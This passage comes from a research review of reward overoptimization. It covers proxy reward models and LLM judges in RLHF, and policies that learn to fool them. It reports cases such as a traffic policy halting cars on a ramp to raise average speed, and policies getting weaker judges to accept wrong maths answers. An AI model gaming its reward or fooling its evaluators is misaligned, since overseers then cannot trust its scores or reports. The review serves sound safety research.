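For a later set of models, they had crowdworkers compare policies from different stages of training. The workers' ratings improved considerably, but by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the predictions were based on single replies added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers scored those conversations instead, the predictions came closer to the human ratings, so the original gap had overstated the reward model's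 error.

Human ratings also suggest that a reward model needs comparisons of the policy's newer answers. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model's comparisons came only from the earliest stage of data collection. The other's came evenly from three stages and included replies from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

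The onset can differ even between two goals of the same policy. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. In one such policy, harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still within the usual range. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues' summaries began to get worse near the top of the reference summaries' range of scores.

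### Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, during much of training, the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of KL divergence. They explain this by considering a small policy change of size ε. The starting policy isn't at a maximum of the reward, so the reward changes roughly in proportion to ε. KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it grows in proportion to ε². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of KL.

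Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. Raising the share of good answers to 55% takes a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the original policy. Raising it to 60% doubles the improvement but takes four times the KL divergence, 0.020 nats.

The researchers found roughly parallel lines for different policy sizes when they used the same reward models. They suggested that developers might therefore be able to predict a large policy's final reward from its starting score and the slope of a small policy's line. Later experiments by Gao and colleagues make such predictions doubtful for true quality, because their larger policy gained less gold reward before peaking at nearly the same KL.

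Bai and colleagues also wondered whether the line might be an upper limit on the reward attainable at a given KL, and this guess has held up better. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proved a limit of exactly this form, σ√(2K), though their proof assumes Gaussian rewards.

### Hand-written rewards and more capable agents

A hand-written reward is a fixed formula, unlike a learned reward model, which changes with its size and training data. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used such formulas in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to study how the policy's capabilities affect reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each proxy with a second formula for the true reward. Some proxies gave a goal too little weight, some replaced it with a related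 measure, and one covered only part of the road network.

Pan and colleagues trained policies whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger policies ended up with lower true reward, and with four of those five the drop was sudden. With the other four proxies, larger policies did not end up with lower true reward. One of these four, in Riverraid, rewarded the player for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned them more points.

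The researchers then varied three other capabilities, using one example of each:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, true reward rose at first and then fell. The same proxy had done no harm when only policy size increased.
- **Precision of actions.** In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.
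- **Quality of information.** In the COVID simulation, more testing for infections slightly lowered the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy reward.

When more capable agents earned less true reward, they therefore didn't always earn more proxy reward. The proxies also weren't obviously bad, since proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation in most cases, even for policies that exploited the difference between them.

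### A sudden change on the highway

One of the sudden transitions occurred in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The policy controlled some of the cars, and the rest followed a model of human driving. The true reward favored short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down.

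A hypothetical example shows why this raises the proxy reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 kilometers to go.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of ramp car | 25 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 25 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| Journey time of highway cars | 120 s | 100 s |
| Journey time of ramp car | 120 s | At least 1,000 s |
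| Average journey time | 120 s | At least 145 s |

The change may be sudden because blocking the ramp is a separate strategy rather than a more extreme form of merging. If so, there would be little warning in the true reward before a policy could find that strategy, so extrapolating from smaller policies would be risky.

The transition in the COVID simulation is more open to interpretation. The proxy reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger policy tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward because restrictions imposed before an outbreak is visible may be unpopular. Some people would consider it the better policy. A hand-written true reward can be exact and yet reflect the researchers' judgment about what matters.

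Pan and colleagues also tested whether they could detect bad policies by how much their actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. One measure of average distance ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one only 53% of the time for the highway proxy just described and 45% of the time for the COVID proxy, when guessing would give 50%. Another measure did better on both proxies but poorly on a different traffic proxy. As with KL divergence, how far a policy has moved is a poor guide to whether its behavior has become worse.

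### What each check can detect

| Check on the proxy | What the researchers varied | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters (Stiennon and colleagues) | Mainly the KL penalty | Small differences in quality |
| Second reward model (Bai and colleagues) | Policy size and reward model size | Mistakes present in both halves of the data |
| Hand-written true reward (Pan and colleagues) | Policy size and other capabilities | The effect of a larger or better-trained proxy |

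Human raters measure the preferences that developers care about, but detecting small differences takes many ratings. If people prefer one policy's summaries to the human-written ones 60% of the time and another's 62% of the time, the difference reaches two standard errors only with about 4,800 comparisons per policy. Stiennon and colleagues' whole dataset had 64,832 comparisons, enough for only 13 policies at that precision. A second reward model can score any number of answers, which let Bai and colleagues follow many more policies throughout training.

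The results from hand-written rewards seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affects the onset, but Pan and colleagues compared trained policies by their size, while Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL. If larger policies moved further from their starting points during training, they could finish with lower true reward even if every policy's true reward peaked at the same distance. Gao and colleagues' language models could also follow instructions from the start, while the traffic policies had to learn their task through the flawed reward. Finally, the gold-model experiment tested only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a sudden transition.

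## Language-model judges of different sizes in the training loop

The proxy can also be a language model that judges which of two answers is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov varied the sizes of both the judge and the policy. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But the judges most accurate on a fixed test set usually didn't produce the best policies.

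### How the judges and policies learned

Raychev and colleagues used creative writing as the task. Their data came from LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt, where the story with more votes counts as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to label about 21,800 pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

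They trained two kinds of judge at each size:

- **Verdict-only judges** output "A" or "B" straight away. They learned by imitating the gold judge's labels.
- **Reasoning judges** write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They learned by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called GRPO. The judge assessed each pair eight times, and training made the attempts that ended in the correct verdict more probable. Nothing in the training checked whether the reasoning itself was sound.

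The reasoning judges also received a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders. The bonus had almost no effect because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts to a standard mean and spread, so rewards of 0 and 2 have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained for about 460 steps with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out.

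The researchers rated the policy every 10 steps using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Ratings are comparable only if the same judge produced them from the same pool of contestants.

### Judges larger than the policy

The table shows the gold ratings of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against five of the judges.

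| Judge | Average of five best ratings | Peak rating | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, verdict-only | 1467 | 1488 | 420 |
| 8 billion, verdict-only | 1513 | 1549 | 460 |
| 14 billion, verdict-only | 1630 | 1719 | 430 |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 1488 | 1507 | 460 |
| 14 billion, reasoning | 1437 | 1451 | 440 |

Verdict-only judges kept improving with size well beyond the size of the policy. The best policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge was 231 points ahead of the best one trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, an expected win rate of 79%. Reasoning judges also improved with size overall, but the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

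These runs provide useful evidence about peak height but little about the onset of overoptimization. All five peaks came within about 40 steps of the end, so the gold rating might have risen further with more training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, using judges that scored each answer from 0 to 9. The gold judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller judges were from a different family, Qwen3. Three different policies trained against verdict-only judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and raised the peak, but the gold score had fallen severely with every judge by the end of training, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

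These results resemble those of Gao and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues measured the delay in training steps, so policies changing more slowly under larger judges could explain part of it.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the policy tended to exploit a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The largest reward model also produced the best style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat quality. Its advantage was smaller on tasks with checkable answers, at about 3% on a mathematics competition and no more than 1% on coding.

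### Elo points per doubling

Raychev and colleagues summarized their results with a formula that is linear in the logarithms of policy size and judge size. They fitted it to the average of each run's five best gold ratings.

| Kind of judge | Elo per doubling of judge size | Elo per doubling of policy size |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 136 | 176 |
| Reasoning | 116 | 119 |

The formula accounts for 95.2% of the variation in the ratings, but it has six coefficients fitted to only 16 data points. Raychev and colleagues warn that the fit describes a sparse set of experiments and doesn't predict what another doubling would add. They didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, and they used the gold judge both to select the best snapshots and to rate them.

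The individual results are less regular than the fit suggests. Going from a 4-billion to an 8-billion-parameter verdict-only judge added 46 points, while going from 8 billion to 14 billion, a smaller relative increase, added 117. For reasoning judges, going from 8 billion to 14 billion lost 51 points.

A larger policy probably writes better stories even before training, and its rating includes that advantage, so the table does not show that developers should enlarge the policy before the judge. The best allocation also depended on the kind of judge. For verdict-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse (1645 against 1513), but for reasoning judges it did worse (1402 against 1488).

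### Larger policies and earlier peaks

To study policy size, Raychev and colleagues fixed the judge at 4 billion parameters. With the verdict-only judge, each larger policy reached a higher gold rating, and the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until late in training, peaking at step 450.

With the reasoning judge, the largest policy again had the highest peak but reached it much sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of training.

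Gao and colleagues expected this pattern in 2022 but didn't find it. They measured the onset in KL divergence, while these peaks are measured in steps. That difference could explain the contrasting results only if larger policies moved further in KL with each step, but in the 2022 experiments the larger policy moved less far.

The surviving KL records aren't reliable enough to answer the question. The researchers smoothed some of them before saving, and it is unclear how others were processed. Some values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

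The exact step at which a rating peaks is also uncertain, because each combination of policy and judge had only one run and the ratings were noisy. In one run with an off-the-shelf judge, the gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps. Noise of this size could easily move a peak along a flat part of the curve, though it is less likely to explain a steady trend from step 130 to the end of training.

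Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't claim to have shown this. Policy size can't be the whole explanation, because the same policies didn't peak early against the verdict-only judge. The reasoning judge may have had a weakness that the verdict-only judge lacked, and a larger policy may have found it faster.

Another experiment suggests that the policies trained against verdict-only judges still had room to improve. The researchers gradually lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, which let the policy move further from its starting point. Over about 260 training steps, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to more than 1,100, though not with every reduction in the coefficient. In the earlier Pythia experiments with ordinary DPO, by contrast, large KL budgets led to an early decline.

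### Accurate judges that train worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge's labels more often than the verdict-only judge did. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The exception was the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

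Across all eight comparisons, the policies trained with verdict-only judges peaked an average of 126 points higher than those trained with reasoning judges, equivalent to a 67% win rate. They then lost an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for the reasoning judges' policies. In five of the eight comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference in peak rating was entirely above zero. But these intervals account only for chance in the matches used for the ratings, not for variation between training runs.

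A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the policy it trained, even when comparing versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each saved version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

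The two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse.

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts every mistake equally, though some mistakes affect the policy more than others. Imagine two judges that each get one pair in five wrong. One makes random mistakes on stories of nearly equal quality, and these mostly cancel out. The other always overrates stories with a certain kind of opening, so its mistakes all push the policy in the same direction. As the policy uses that opening more often, the second judge's accuracy on the policy's stories will drop, while its accuracy on the original test set stays the same.

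Raychev and colleagues make a similar point using the DPO loss. Flipping the label on a pair changes the update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with equal error rates can train a policy very differently. The policy also never learns from pairs on which its judge gives contradictory verdicts, and these pairs differ between judges. The researchers didn't measure how much either effect contributed.

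A small difference in static accuracy can reveal very little, as with Liu and colleagues' judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed test answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, verdict-only | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14 billion, verdict-only, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
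| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Rises |

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than one point in agreement, but the gold score fell with one and rose with the other. The gold score also fell with the judge that had the highest agreement of all, a verdict-only model. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, the same method used for the reasoning judge that failed here.

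When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising gold scores, however, they found that the policies had learned to exploit the gold judge as well. The same kind of answer also scored highly on a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. So a judge that learns to copy the gold judge's reasoning may lead the policy to the gold judge's weaknesses. In that case, true quality can fall without any decline in gold score.

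### Test sets that reward the wrong thing

Other researchers have found a similar mismatch with ordinary reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and found that equally accurate reward models sometimes produced quite different policies.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test sets that would make better predictions. They worked with mathematics problems, where they could measure true quality by checking the answer. They first gave each of 14 public reward models a score, γ, for its degree of overoptimization under best-of-n:

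γ = area between the proxy and gold curves / area under the gold curve

Both curves are fits of the 2022 best-of-n formula, with d on the horizontal axis and n up to 1,024. γ is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the gold reward is always half the proxy score, even if the gold reward never falls. γ therefore measures the gap between proxy and gold reward and doesn't locate the onset of overoptimization.

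Kim and colleagues then compared γ with the reward models' accuracy on 16 differently designed test sets. One followed the mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and tested whether reward models preferred correct human solutions to incorrect ones by GPT-4. Accuracy on this test accounted for only 3% of the variation in γ when correctness was the gold standard and the policy was a model specialized for mathematics.

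Length was part of the problem, because a reward model could pass the test by favoring short solutions. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones averaged 407. One 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored 95.1% on the test, but its accuracy dropped to 20.2% when the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step. With the specialist policy, this model had the worst γ of the 14 reward models.

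The best design used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models and counted a problem as passed only if every correct solution scored above every incorrect one. Accuracy on this test accounted for 94% of the variation in γ. But the designs that matched γ most closely didn't predict results after PPO best. One design accounted for about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another accounted for more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict pass rule, which suits best-of-n because only the top-ranked answer matters there. PPO also depends on how stable the scores are as a training signal.

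The study compares reward models of different sizes within only one family, InternLM2. With the specialist policy, the 20-billion-parameter version had a slightly worse γ than the 7-billion-parameter version (0.66 against 0.60, where lower is better). The larger version also had the worse γ with a general-purpose Llama policy, but that policy solved slightly more problems after PPO training with it (29.4% against 28.9%). Differences this small are poor evidence of a trend in either direction.

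### Scores that are too close together

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues explain why even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor teacher. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those below it. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from.

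They measure this by the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one the other half. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, a variance of 0.16. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second gives a much weaker signal.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to

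variance^(−1/3).

The second reward model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its lower bound is about 12 times higher. The bound applies to improvement in both the true reward and the proxy score. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would increase the variance but also amplify the noise in the training signal. Scaling the rewards didn't change the pattern in the researchers' preliminary experiments.

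To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows four of the rewards they compared.

| Reward used for training | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on standard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
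| Proxy trained only on standard answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with the scores pushed closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The last reward ranks all answers perfectly, but it raised true quality more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. Over the first two epochs or so, one proxy even worked better than the gold reward itself. Across the rewards they tested, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy did best, with a correlation of 0.94. (The negative correlation for accuracy is partly a product of the experiment, which deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance.)

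Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the imperfect proxies, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Score variance therefore affects how quickly a policy improves, and accuracy has more influence on how far it can improve. A reward model with closely spaced scores could appear to delay overoptimization when results are plotted against training steps, because the policy changes more slowly.

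Under best-of-n, the spacing of the scores makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In practice, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models did well on its benchmark and under best-of-n but poorly in PPO, because they were built on a different model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. For six reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the PPO results were all between 59.5 and 60.4.

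Score variance can't explain Raychev and colleagues' results in the same way. Their judges only picked the better story, so each pair the policy learned from counted as a full preference, however close the two stories were. Kim and colleagues' explanation fits better, because the judges were tested on human-written stories, and the policies' stories may have differed from those in ways that mattered.

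### How far to trust the gold judge

The verdict-only judges' advantage might also come from the gold judge, which was a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as every smaller judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories, trained judges may revert to the preferences they had before training. If the gold judge and the verdict-only judges share those preferences, the gold ratings would favor policies trained by verdict-only judges, whether or not people would prefer their stories. They propose comparing the gold judge with the untrained model it was built from, on both human stories and the policies' stories, but haven't done so.

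In a small check, another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from the best-rated snapshots of 4-billion-parameter policies trained with the two kinds of judge. Stories from the policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Those stories won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

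The researchers call the check inconclusive. But the gold ratings for these policies imply about 60 wins out of 80, so any advantage under the second judge was much smaller. That judge had different instructions, which may explain some of the difference, and it belongs to the same model family as the gold judge. No people rated the stories.

A policy could also get a high gold rating while writing repetitive stories. When both the policy and the verdict-only judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best-rated snapshot began with the same line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so its ratings couldn't account for how often that line appeared in the policy's other stories.

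## How fast and how far judges are fooled on checkable and rubric-graded tasks

In mathematics, researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the correct answers, so they don't need a larger model to stand in for true quality. Rubrics split quality into separate criteria, which makes open-ended answers easier to check too, though less conclusively. On both kinds of task, policies generally end up fooling stronger judges less often than weaker ones. It is less clear whether policies also take longer to start fooling stronger judges, and researchers disagree about whether the timing depends on the judge alone or on the judge's ability relative to the policy's.

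### Onset and depth of a judge's errors

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of the test problems. An untrained judge assessed whether each solution's final answer was correct, given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The policy earned more reward the more strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO with no KL penalty.

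For each pairing of policy and judge, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. Some wrong answers also passed. The "fooled fraction" h counts only the wrong answers that the judge newly accepts as training goes on:

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts now, and F₀ is the share it accepted before training. If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training and accepts 60% now, h is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

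Wang defines onset as the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows, and also reports onsets for a threshold of 0.3. Depth is the average of h over steps 101 to 150, which Wang calls the plateau.

This onset differs from the peak in gold reward, and these runs had no clear peak. Average test accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points in any pairing, while the judges accepted more and more answers. Accuracy fell sharply with the weakest judges. For the smaller policy, it dropped from 33% to 9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

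To test whether the judges had caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy gained 5 points, so the judges had caused its earlier stagnation. The smaller policy gained only 2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its training may have been too short to teach it much.

Accuracy on randomly sampled answers to the training problems rose and then fell in 11 of the 12 pairings, the same shape as an ordinary overoptimization curve. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, however, most of the rise came from the policy giving its most probable answer more consistently. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points on randomly sampled answers over the first 50 steps, but by only 3.5 points (within error) on its most probable answers.

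### Depth depends on the judge

Before training, Wang measured how well each judge could tell correct answers from wrong ones, using AUC, the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Step at which h reaches 0.3 | Depth |
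|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

In every family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply. The difference was largest between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges and barely significant for OLMo-2. In the Llama and OLMo-2 families, the judges also came from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

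Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval was calculated as if the pairings were independent, but many share a judge or a policy, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Neither size nor AUC alone is enough to predict depth. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths from 0.37 to 0.85, depending on the model family. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost the same AUC but depths of 0.67 and 0.82. Wang also tested predictions on three judges that were not used to choose the predictors. Ranking them by AUC gave the correct order of depth, but a random ranking would do so one time in six.

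Even the best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, went from accepting 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to accepting 47%. Most of the accepted wrong answers that Wang examined were fluent, ordinary-looking solutions with a flawed plan or an arithmetic slip. They were usually no longer than the ones the judges rejected, so length doesn't explain the mistakes.

### Larger judges and the same wrong answers

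If a policy learns to fool one judge, a larger judge catches only some of its mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, using the model as its own judge. An answer format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning kept accuracy at around 20%, but by the end of training the judge accepted 94% of the answers. Zhou then had other judges score the wrong answers.

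| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |

The policy never trained against the two larger judges, so these figures may understate how far it could fool them. A larger judge brought no visible benefit when the policy grew with it. When Zhou used 8- and 14-billion-parameter models as both policy and judge, the judges ended up accepting 93% and 89% of wrong answers, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems (89%).

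Zhou also points out that the policy's accuracy limits the proxy-gold gap, measured here as the judge's acceptance rate minus the policy's accuracy. A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so the gap can't exceed the policy's error rate. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and the observed gap was 74. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was 9 points. A capable policy can therefore have a small gap even if its judge accepts most of its wrong answers. Wang's fooled fraction avoids this problem because it is calculated over wrong answers only.

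Changing the judge's procedure helped much more than making the judge larger. The 4-billion-parameter judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute each one, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This only works if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same procedure helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse.

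### The dispute over the policy-judge gap

According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If so, improving the policy can worsen reward hacking even if the judge stays the same. Alternatively, when reward hacking begins may depend on the judge's weaknesses, regardless of the policy's ability.

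Wang tested the two views by defining the gap as

log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)),

where accuracy is the policy's before training. A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy, which should delay the onset if the gap sets the pace. Wang chose two pairs of runs in advance in which the run with the larger gap had the less discriminating judge.

| Pair | Policy | Judge | Gap | Judge's AUC | Step at which h reaches 0.5 | Depth |
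|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

The judge's lead over the policy did not determine how soon it was fooled in either pair. In the first pair, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The two runs also differed in KL divergence, which few studies of judges report reliably. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, h reached 0.3 at 5 to 7 nats, compared with 14 to 16 nats with the 7-billion-parameter judge, so the delay wasn't only because the policy changed more slowly.

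The 12 pairings don't settle the dispute. For any one policy, the gap and the AUC rank the judges identically, so only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the two measures. The onset at h = 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the AUC and 0.15 with the gap, but both intervals include zero. The difference between the correlations could be anywhere from 0 to 0.91.

Wang's judges were also mostly larger than the policies, while the DeepMind claim is about weaker judges. The one exception paired the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. The policy fooled this judge about as quickly and as much as it fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a similar AUC. But the smaller judge could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, nearly as many as the policy, so it was hardly weaker than the policy.

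The DeepMind experiments did use a weaker judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The policy began slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 67% and soon overtook it. Unlike in Wang's runs, true quality had a clear peak. Accuracy on new problems reached 72.6%, then fell as the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With a reward for correct answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

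The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy learned to fool it faster. This agrees with the paper's claim, but it would also happen if only the judge's own ability mattered, because the restrictions both lowered that ability and widened the judge's disadvantage relative to the policy. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to train policies of different abilities against the same judge.

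In the paper's debate method, the policy model also plays a critic, which argues against each solution before the judge decides. Debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline. When the researchers added a rebuttal from the policy, accuracy with the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's verdicts were less accurate from the start but deteriorated at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more than the initial accuracy.

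How fast the policy learned to fool the judge also depended on factors other than the judge's abilities. The policy learned faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one. It learned to fool the weakened judge more slowly when the prompt told the policy to give wrong answers, probably because it first had to learn to ignore the instruction.

Training on a random 20% of the prompts sped up reward hacking and lowered accuracy on new problems. Using fewer prompts hurt generalization much more when the reward came from correct answers than when it came from the judge. This may be because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy might then learn to fool a judge from only a few prompts.

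### Larger policies against the same judge

If the gap determines how quickly a judge is fooled, a larger policy should fool a given judge sooner. Wang's results are mixed. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, h reached 0.3 at step 17 for the smaller policy and step 23 for the larger one, the opposite of the expected order. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached 0.5 at step 90 and the smaller one at an estimated step 192, but the two reached 0.3 at nearly the same time.

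The choice of threshold probably explains the second result. The plateau for the 7-billion-parameter judge was around 0.4, so small fluctuations could determine whether and when a run reached 0.5. Three of the smaller policy's four runs never did. Like the 2022 comparison of two policy sizes, these experiments provide no good evidence that larger policies begin to overoptimize sooner.

### How a policy finds a judge's weaknesses

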